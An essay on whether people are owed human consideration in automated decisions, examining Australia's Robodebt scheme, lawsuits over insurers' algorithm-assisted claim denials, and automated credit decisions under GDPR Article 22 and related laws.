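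A lack of practical consideration helps explain why the evidence was so poor. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* notes that most Centrelink customers need their benefits to survive, and that Centrelink therefore used to make sure a debt existed before sending a notice. Anyone who took the warehouse worker's interests seriously would have wanted that check. Robodebt's designers consulted no welfare organisations and left it to her to disprove the debt.

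Robodebt's designers gave very little consideration, so the scheme doesn't show what careful designers could achieve. It is therefore limited evidence about step 4 of the five-step argument, which is that designers' consideration can't replace consideration of each person.

### The officials who ran it

The version that staff ran by hand in 2015 used the same method as the later computer system. When people didn't respond, staff relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt. These officials could presumably have seen that a year's pay is a poor guide to what someone earned in one fortnight, but their instructions gave them no reason to look further. The lack of a moral agent therefore doesn't seem to explain the computer system's faults.

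Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in January 2017 to warn that it was raising debts that didn't exist. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* reports that nobody listened and she resigned that July. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* quotes her as saying that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". Johnson (2023) reports anonymous submissions to the commission saying that frontline staff and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal.

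Taylor, as a moral agent, saw that the work was wrong and said so, which the averaging program could not do. This didn't help the people who received the debts, because she had no power to stop the debts being issued. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could cancel a debt. Several of them ruled that averaging could not prove that someone owed a debt, but the department corrected only the individual cases and kept using averaging, so anyone who didn't appeal got no benefit from the tribunal's judgment.

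Senior officials also made Robodebt worse by deceiving each other, which is partly why it lasted as long as it did. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its findings on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department's officers while they prepared the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. The NACC cleared the other four and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government has since released the sealed chapter of the royal commission's report that recommended these and other investigations.

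Unlike a computer system, Withnell and Wilson can at least answer for what they did. This is the argument from blame, but it doesn't show that they would have treated a person who owed money more considerately than the system would. In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services". Whether this helps claimants depends on how much authority those humans have.

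### The right to be an exception

The warehouse worker was an exception to the assumption that people earn steadily. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that nobody should presume a data-driven rule fits a particular person, even if the rule is very accurate overall. Under this view, before applying a rule in a way that would harm someone, a decision-maker must take enough care to rule out that she is an exception, and more serious harms call for more care. The decision-maker can be a human or a machine. Robodebt's rule was written by officials rather than learned from data, but it raises the same problem.

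Cen and Raghavan propose judging such decisions by three factors. *Individualisation* is how much the rule considers the person's circumstances. Averaging used an annual figure and the employer's dates, whereas checking payslips would have been much more individualised. More detail isn't always better, though. A medical program that compares a patient with similar past patients will find very few matches if it considers her height and weight in every year of her life.

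*Uncertainty* can come from missing information that somebody could obtain, or from unpredictability that no information would remove. The uncertainty about the warehouse worker was entirely of the first kind, because her employer knew what it had paid her. A prediction that she will commit fraud next year would involve both kinds, since she may not have decided yet.

The more *harm* a decision could do, the less uncertainty is acceptable. Cen and Raghavan imagine deciding at birth whether to lock someone up for life because they might commit murder. Even if the decision-maker knew everything about the baby, too much would still depend on what happened later. A welfare department could accept more uncertainty before sending a polite question than before sending debt collectors.

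The right concerns how a decision is made, so a careful decision can respect it and still turn out to be wrong. A court that sentenced people by flipping a coin would violate it even when the coin gave the right sentence. Like the five-step argument, the right can therefore count against a correct decision. Cen and Raghavan also worry about scale. If many welfare agencies used the same program to predict fraud, a person it misjudged would be turned away by all of them, and because she never received benefits, later data would contain nothing to correct the mistake.

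Robodebt did badly on all three factors, and a department that respected this right would have raised few of the false debts. The mother with the sick son is a harder case, because she certainly owes the money. Individualisation could bring her son's illness into the decision, but none of the three factors determines how much it should count. Harm is mostly a reason to demand more certainty, and her debt is already certain.

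Cen and Raghavan base the right to be an exception partly on dignity, and one of their examples suggests a broader version of that right. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected automatic death sentences and required consideration of the offender's character and record. Even a man who is certainly guilty of murder has a claim to that consideration, so a person can be an exception to a rule even when the rule gets the facts of his case right.

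### Individual justice

The idea of *individual justice*, discussed in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022), applies more directly to the mother. It means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide it. A program that takes account of her son's illness still treats the mother as one of a group, debtors with sick children, and adding further details only makes the group smaller.

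People may not avoid generalising either. If an officer cancels the debt because the woman is caring for a sick child, we would call the officer arbitrary for not doing the same for the next parent in that position. An officer can learn from a letter that something matters even though no rule mentions it, but a language model can now do some of this too. Binns's conclusion is therefore easier to defend if individual justice requires somebody not only to avoid comparing cases but also to treat the illness as a reason.

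Binns also raises two difficulties for combining algorithms with human judgment. Individual justice has to coexist with other kinds, such as consistency, and people may not all get an equal share of it. A department that sent a case to an officer only when the debtor phoned to complain would give individual justice to confident people and an automated answer to everyone else. But Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups don't fundamentally conflict. The department could remove much of the unfairness by offering everyone the same hearing.

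### Rules against discretion

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defends rules against the wish to decide every case on its merits. He accepts that any rule will sometimes give the wrong result. A restaurant that bans dogs because dogs annoy customers will turn away some dogs that would have annoyed nobody. But without the rule, somebody at the door would have to judge each dog, and might judge badly. Schauer therefore asks whether the rule's mistakes are worse than the mistakes people would make without it.

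In welfare, rules are also more predictable. A man deciding whether to accept extra shifts at Christmas needs to know how much benefit he'll lose, and he can't know that if the amount depends on what an officer thinks is fair. Rules also treat people equally, at least in the sense that two people with the same debt get the same bill. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Schauer argues that equality often means treating people alike even though they differ in ways that matter.

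Rules can also protect people from prejudiced officials. In the mid-twentieth century, welfare workers in parts of the American South used vague requirements for a "suitable home" to refuse help to black mothers. A fixed test of income would have given them less room to do so. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm (2022)* makes the similar point that the algorithms implicit in human decision-making are arguably more complex and more open to abuse than digital ones.

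Robodebt supports Schauer more than its reputation suggests. Australian law already had a good rule that based each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might be inconsistent with this rule. Officials caused the false debts by departing from it, and claimants could defeat those debts in court because the rule was written down. If the law had let the department recover whatever seemed reasonable, the warehouse worker would have had a much weaker case.

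The rule correctly determines how much Centrelink overpaid the mother, but it doesn't cover whether taking the money back now would be decent. Nobody can list every good reason for leniency in advance, so somebody or something needs the power to depart from the rule.

### Who should be able to waive a debt

Lawmakers can build many exceptions into a system without giving anyone discretion. Australia recently raised the limit for waiving small, accidental debts to $250. The Department of Social Services' *Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system* expected this to cancel or prevent around 1.2 million debts in 2025–26. No officer could have considered that many cases individually, and people whose debts were waived are unlikely to mind that no moral agent considered theirs. A system can also be instructed to stop and ask for payslips whenever the evidence leaves real doubt,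 which would satisfy much of what Cen and Raghavan want.

Built-in rules can also work against debtors. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26*, the law that raised the limit also retrospectively validated income apportionment, an unlawful way of calculating income that Centrelink had used until December 2020. The digest found no clear justification for this in the government's explanatory materials. Parliament can make a doubtful debt enforceable, but that doesn't settle whether it would be right to collect the money from a particular person.

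The same law widened the power to waive debts in "special circumstances", which leaves room for judgment. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt, and respond proportionately to hardship. Its recommendations on automation call for plain explanations, published rules and a clear route to review, but don't require a human to make the original decision. Ministers say the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney, in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions.

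A language model could read the mother's letter and recommend a waiver. The department could go further and let it grant waivers but not refuse them. If the system cancelled her debt, she would have little to complain about. Taxpayers might think it too generous, but they would be objecting to its accuracy. If it found no good reason to cancel the debt, the case would go to an officer with the authority to cancel it. Officers should read the letter before seeing the system's conclusion, or they may assume that every case they receive is a weak one.

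This arrangement puts the moral agent where one is most needed according to the five-step argument, when the state has heard a plea of hardship and is about to insist on the money anyway. The reviews would take staff time. At its height Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week, and if each had led to a two-hour review, the department would have needed more than a thousand full-time officers. But accurate pay data would remove most of the cases, and automatic waivers many of the rest. Robodebt also saved less staff time than planned, because its online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer enquiries.

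The reason for involving an officer is weak when someone owes $300 and can repay it at $10 a fortnight. An automated refusal with an easy appeal would probably be good enough. The reason is much stronger for the mother, who might spend years repaying $2,600 out of a carer's benefit.

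## Refusing to pay for medical treatment

A welfare agency could let software cancel debts but leave every refusal to an officer. American health insurers already promise something similar. UnitedHealthcare's insurance documents state that its clinical staff and physicians decide which care it will cover. Patients have sued UnitedHealthcare and another large insurer, Cigna, alleging that computer systems made the decisions and employees did little more than approve them. If the patients are right, employees signed off on the decisions, but perhaps no human considered the patients' cases.

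### Gene Lokken's nursing care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, private insurance that the US government funds for older people. According to the lawsuit, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, Lokken spent a month in a nursing facility before his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later, the insurer decided he could safely go home, although a therapist's notes described his muscles as paralysed and weak. He lost his appeal, stayed in the facility, and paid about $150,000 over the following year, until he died.

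The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients and estimates how long the patient will need care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the estimated time ran out, whatever the patient's doctors advised, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT had reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days (less than five hours for a 20-day stay).

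A naviHealth spokesman said in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* that nH Predict is only a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's medical records show the fractures, that he appealed, and that it didn't cover his later care. It denies almost everything the plaintiffs say about nH Predict.

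Courts have not yet decided who is right. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith. Federal law blocked the others, but he could decide these two by comparing what UnitedHealth did with what its documents promised. The ruling is not evidence that the plaintiffs' facts are true, because a judge must assume at this stage that they are.

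The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves the dispute mainly about what UnitedHealth used nH Predict for from July 2019 onwards, since the company's lawyers argued that it did not use the program earlier. They also called the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", and the court left that question for later. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether anyone designed the program to replace doctors' decisions, and on how managers evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. Those documents may show whether employees were free to disagree with the program's estimates.

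Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. These dates may slip, because the court has since postponed one deadline and asked both sides for a proposal on further extensions (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

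HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces the widely reported 90% error rate for nH Predict to the lawsuit, which bases it on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all refusals could be much lower.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general, gives more reliable figures. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of the appeals, or 97% where naviHealth had issued the refusal. Out of every 100 refusals, the insurers reversed about 17 and upheld one, and nobody contested the other 82. These figures don't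 show that software caused the mistakes, because the inspector general's summary doesn't mention nH Predict and some patients may have sent new evidence with their appeals. But since the insurers reversed nearly all the refusals that were appealed, their initial reviews were probably not very careful.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx system, which handles claims for cheaper care, checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Patients sued that July, and their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors refused claims in batches of hundreds or thousands.

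Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. It defends PxDx as an industry-standard review. It also says that three of the plaintiffs never had claims refused through PxDx, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that it is an "algorithm". Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters little here, because a doctor who ran through a paper checklist in 1.2 seconds would give the patient no more thought.

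In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. Courthouse News reports that he thought a medical director who only "pushes the button" would be going against the plain language of the insurance plan. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Like Tunheim, he was ruling on allegations, not evidence.

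Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a filing by both sides. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027, and the two sides have proposed delaying several earlier deadlines by a few weeks.

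### Approving without knowing why

Suppose an AI system recommends, without explanation, that an insurer stop paying for Lokken's care, and the insurer's doctor approves the recommendation. Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that she was only an instrument of the system, even though it seems natural to say that she refused him. In their view, a person exercises agency by knowing and adopting reasons for what she does, as a woman does when she gives money to a friend because he is in need. If Lokken asked the doctor why she had refused him, she could only cite the AI's recommendation.

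Brand and Nannini think this matters morally because people who have duties to each other must be able to share their reasons. They conclude that organisations using AI have a duty to provide explanations. The doctor could then consider whether the reasons were good, and either make them her own or reject the recommendation.

An obvious objection is that doctors constantly rely on results they can't explain. A doctor who prescribes iron because of a blood test may have no idea how the laboratory's machine works, but nobody would call her the machine's instrument. She has good reason to trust it because it is nearly always right. An insurer's doctor might have the same reason to trust nH Predict.

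The objection shows that Brand and Nannini go too far if they mean that every such approval is arbitrary. But the blood test gives the doctor one fact, and she still decides what to do about it for her patient. If the insurer's doctor accepts a recommendation to refuse, she has decided for herself only that the program is trustworthy. That decision may be sensible, but she would have made the same one for any other patient, so she has not treated anything about Lokken as a reason to pay or not to pay.

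Explanations alone would not fix this. A doctor using PxDx can understand that Cigna doesn't accept a certain test for a certain diagnosis. If she then refuses 50 claims with one click, she knows the reason for every refusal but nothing about the patients. Conversely, a doctor who reads Lokken's file and forms her own view about his therapy doesn't need to know how nH Predict reached its estimate. She needs reasons that apply to him, and it matters less whether the program's estimate was based on the same ones.

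### How well people check machines

Many laws assume that a human reviewer will catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world, 20 of which restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green found that most research available at the time suggested people could not reliably do the checking these policies expected of them. One common problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite good evidence against it.

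Green also argues that requiring human oversight can make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems, because it reassures the public. Green wants agencies to justify in writing their use of an algorithm, with evidence that any human checks work, and to get public approval before they start.

Experiments on doctors have since supported Green's view. In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The experimenters deliberately made 12 of its suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

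In "Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients" (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize bad advice from AI. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, which should have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The 2.2-point difference was small enough to be due to chance.

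Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult advice from a language model. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73%, while those given error-free advice scored 85%. The trial was small, and the experimenters chose how often the model erred, so we can't use the results to estimate how often doctors would be misled in practice.

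Adding a person can even make decisions less accurate. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" (2024). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Anyone who thinks patients are owed a human decision therefore has to accept that the decision may sometimes be less accurate.

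All these experiments test whether doctors get the facts right, so they mostly concern epistemic rather than practical consideration. But a doctor who doesn't notice that a scan contradicts the computer is unlikely to notice that a frail man has nobody to look after him at home. An insurer's reviewers may also have managers counting how often they disagree with the AI, which the doctors in the experiments did not.

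### Taking the blame without control

If reviewers can't check a system properly, their main function may be to take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of a technical system the operator had little control over.

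One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Much of the blame fell on them, although automation had left them little chance to practise flying by hand at that height. Clyde (2021) makes a similar complaint in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. People who review automated decisions for technology companies take on responsibility for those decisions but have no power over how the system works, while the executives who do have that power escape responsibility.

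So far, the patients are suing the companies rather than the insurers' doctors, so the doctors have not become crumple zones in this sense. A doctor's signature can still protect an insurer by making a refusal look like a medical judgment. A patient who learns that a physician reviewed her case may assume that her own doctor was wrong and give up.

Such a doctor still bears some responsibility. She can refuse to sign 50 denials she hasn't read, whereas a pilot can't refuse to fly the plane after the autopilot has disconnected. She may lose her job for refusing, which reduces her blame but doesn't remove it. Human sign-off therefore gives the patient somebody to accuse, as Semler thinks a victim should have. But the patient can accuse her only of not looking at his case, which is very different from weighing it and deciding wrongly.

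### Laws on who may refuse

California already required a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity before it passed Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The new law sets out the clinician's duties in more detail. She must be competent in the clinical issues involved, and she must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may help, but it may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It also may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of other patients.

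The ban on relying solely on group data seems to apply closely to nH Predict, but the law would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota explained that federal standards for Medicare Advantage override state laws about those plans, except laws on licensing and solvency. Under Medicare Advantage's own rule, which Medscape described as new in 2023, insurers may not rely on an algorithm in place of the patient's circumstances, and a physician or another suitable professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity.

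Other states passed laws in 2025, some of which took effect in 2026, and they differ in what they demand:

- Texas forbids the companies that review care for insurers to use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", though they may use one for administrative support and for detecting fraud.
- Maryland's law resembles California's and says that software may not deny, delay or modify care.
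- Nebraska, since January 2026, has only forbidden insurers to make an AI algorithm the *sole* basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary.
- Arizona, since July 2026, has required a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

An insurer could satisfy Nebraska's rule with very little human involvement. If a doctor glances at the file before approving the program's recommendation, the insurer can say the program was not the only basis for the decision. European law on automated decisions has a similar weakness. Texas's rule restricts the program much more, but it doesn't ensure that the doctor pays attention, so a tired doctor working from a paper checklist would still comply.

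California and Arizona come closest to requiring consideration, because they tell the reviewer to think about the individual patient. But "considering" a patient's circumstances could mean only checking them against a list of criteria, which would be epistemic consideration. The requirement is also hard to enforce. A regulator can be sure that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a file didn't consider it, but can't be sure that one who spent five minutes did.

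The US government has meanwhile brought AI into traditional Medicare, which it runs itself. Traditional Medicare has seldom used *prior authorisation*, in which a patient's doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states, including Texas, Ohio and Arizona. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that Medicare thinks doctors overuse, such as skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

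Under WISeR, software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician with relevant expertise may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's rules. This requirement mainly concerns the clinician's qualifications and barely specifies how much of the thinking she must do. The companies that employ these clinicians also earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they gain from refusals. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and allows doctors to resubmit requests as often as they like. These safeguards should catch some bad refusals, but clinicians are less likely to feel free to approve requests when their employer profits from refusing them.

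### What a reviewer would need

A reviewer at Lokken's insurer who wanted to give him practical consideration would need time to read his records and perhaps telephone his therapist. She would also need to know the reasons for the recommendation and his doctor's reasons for disagreeing. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth's reports were confidential and that employees could not show them to patients or their doctors. If so, the therapist had no way to point out that an estimate had left something out.

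The reviewer would also need the power to override the recommendation and approve another two weeks of therapy herself. Finally, she would need to know that she wouldn't be penalised for doing so. A manager who lets staff override a program but marks them down whenever a patient stays longer than predicted discourages them from using that power. An insurer would have to stop judging reviewers by how closely they follow the program, and stop paying them more for refusing claims.

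Even with all this, a reviewer might defer to the program out of habit, so, like the welfare officers, she should reach her own view before seeing its recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs of this kind on 199 people in "To Trust or to Think" (2021), and found that they reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a busy reviewer may look for ways around them. An insurer could also slip invented cases with bad recommendations into the queue to see whether reviewers object, as airports do with images of weapons on baggage scanners. In some of these cases, the facts should be accurate but the program should have ignored a good reason to pay, which a reviewer who only checks facts will miss.

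Her contract might still limit what she can do. An insurer agrees to pay for necessary care, not for everything that would be kind, and other customers pay if she approves too much. But "necessary" leaves room for judgment. Someone has to decide whether a small chance of walking again justifies another month of therapy for a 91-year-old man, and his hopes for the time he has left are surely relevant.

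Clyde objects that careful review defeats the purpose of automation, because a company with enough staff to review every decision properly could have them make the decisions instead. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 refusals, they would have needed 25,000 hours instead of 100, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. But an insurer could still automate most of the work by leaving approvals to software, as the welfare agency could. In the inspector general's figures, insurers refused only 12% of requests for nursing care.

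It is worth a doctor's time to review the case of a man who may lose his nursing care, but not every claim for a cheap blood test. An insurer could instead publish a rule that it doesn't pay for a certain test with a certain diagnosis, let software apply it, and offer a human review to anyone who asks. Patients would get at least as much consideration as they do from a doctor who clicks on 50 names at once, and the insurer wouldn't have told them that a doctor had looked at their case.

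## Granting or refusing a loan

Loan applications, like claims for cheap blood tests, seem well suited to automation. Banks handle thousands of them and have used statistics to assess them for decades. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded the company now called FICO, which sold lenders a system that gave applicants points for facts such as how long they had held a job. But a refusal can matter a great deal to the applicant. If people have a general right to a human decision, and not just a right to human judges or jurors, that right should apply to lending.

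A *credit score* estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, based on the records of earlier borrowers. Suppose the woman who wants £4,000 for a car applies to a bank that earns £600 on such a loan if the borrower repays and loses £2,500 if she doesn't. The bank gains on average only if her chance of default is below about 19%, the point at which the expected gain (81% of £600) roughly equals the expected loss (19% of £2,500). If her score implies a 22% chance, the bank would lose £82 on average, so it refuses.

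The refusal is correct for the bank, but she would probably have repaid the loan. Out of 100 applicants with her score, 78 would repay. The bank can't tell which ones, so it does better by refusing all 100. Its calculation doesn't include what the car would do for her.

### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), traces the right to a 1978 French data protection law, which forbade courts to base any judgment of a person's conduct on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Public bodies and private firms could use such processing, but not as the only basis for a decision. The EU adopted a similar right in 1995. Huq found little evidence of what EU lawmakers hoped to achieve with it, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) notes that it led to very little enforcement.

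The current version is Article 22 of the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Article 22 has three exceptions. A lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. Where the lender relies on the contract or her consent, she can still give her point of view, contest the decision, and ask for a human to intervene, but she can't insist that a human make the decision in the first place. EU guidance adds that a lender can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely approve the results without real review. The employee must have the authority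 and competence to change them.

When an applicant has missed payments because she was ill, Article 22 allows an automated decision to use her illness, which is health data, only with her explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. The lender can comply most easily by making its system ignore the illness. This protects sick people from discrimination, but it also excludes the reason she missed payments, which a considerate loan officer would most want to know.

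Often one company calculates an applicant's credit score and another makes the loan. A score can therefore shape a decision that a human formally makes, as a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, pointed out, and this seemed to leave the applicant unprotected. The EU Court of Justice addressed this gap in December 2023, in a case where a German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA wouldn't explain the score in detail and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

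A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. In February 2025 the court ruled that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

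These rulings help applicants find mistakes. A woman who learns that she would have got the loan with two fewer missed payments can check whether the lender counted them correctly. But the explanation is about her data, and it could be complete even if nobody had considered whether her illness excused the missed payments.

The right has also spread beyond the EU. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), lists versions of it in China's 2021 data protection law, some American states' consumer laws, and an African Union treaty. He thinks it is on its way to becoming a universal human right, but notes that some versions ban certain decisions while others only let people opt out or appeal.

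### Changes in Britain and the EU

If the woman lives in Britain, Article 22 no longer protects her in its original form. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, replaced it with rules that generally allow fully automated decisions, meaning those in which no human is meaningfully involved. The bank must tell her about such a decision, let her respond, and have a person intervene if she asks. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, so the bank still has a reason to make its system ignore her illness.

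The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. At present, a bank whose staff could easily make the decision will struggle to show that automation is necessary for the contract. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns that the proposal could make automation lawful just because a company's business model depends on it. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns against such changes, but credit is an obvious case where this could happen.

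The EU's member states seem unwilling to go that far. In February 2026 a draft of their common position dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and *Datenschutz-Reform*, a German news report. They agreed on their final position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions no change to Article 22 and reports that the European Parliament had yet to agree on its own position. Article 22 stays as it is until the member states and the Parliament agree on a text.

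Since 20 November 2026, EU member states have had to apply a new, stricter consumer credit directive. It lets applicants ask a human to explain and review a creditworthiness assessment that involved automated processing. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if the decision wasn't based solely on that processing. The directive also bars lenders from using health data to assess creditworthiness, even when a human does the assessment.

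### Huq on accuracy and being heard

Huq argues that none of the usual reasons for a right to a human decision justifies it. He writes about decisions by the state, such as granting bail or welfare, but most of his reasoning also applies to a bank. He points out that no decision is wholly automatic, because people choose the data, the goal and the design of every system. The right must therefore be a right to have a human step in *after* the machine has classified somebody. The question is then what involving a human at that point achieves.

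One reason to have a person decide on a loan would be greater accuracy. Huq replies that where a machine and a person can do the same task, the machine usually makes fewer mistakes overall. Nobody has a right to a mistake-free decision anyway, and people can demand only a system with an acceptable rate of error. Criminal courts, for example, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong.

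Huq is more troubled by mistakes that fall mostly on one group. Suppose 1,000 people under 25 and 1,000 older people apply for loans. Each applicant has either a 25% or a 5% chance of default, and the bank refuses everyone in the riskier category. If that category includes 500 of the younger applicants but only 200 of the older ones, the bank will refuse 44% of the younger applicants who would have repaid and 16% of the older ones, even though the score is equally reliable for both groups. Huq thinks this is a serious fairness problem, but having loan officers decide would not solve it. If their estimates of risk were as accurate as the score, they would face the same difficulty, and if their estimates were less accurate, they would turn away more people who would have repaid.

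People may also want to take part in decisions about themselves, even if it makes no difference to the result. Huq doubts that this interest is strong enough to support a right. American defendants may represent themselves in court, but only under rules so formal that most of them can hardly follow the proceedings. He also denies that human decisions are always more dignified. A stranger who quickly ranks you by your failings may humiliate you more than a machine would. This is plausible for credit, since many people would rather disclose a missed payment on a website than to a bank manager they might meet at the school gate. Huq also considers the hope that a human would show mercy, but replies that nobody has a right to it.

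A better reason for applicants to take part is that they may have information the machine lacks. Huq discusses a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

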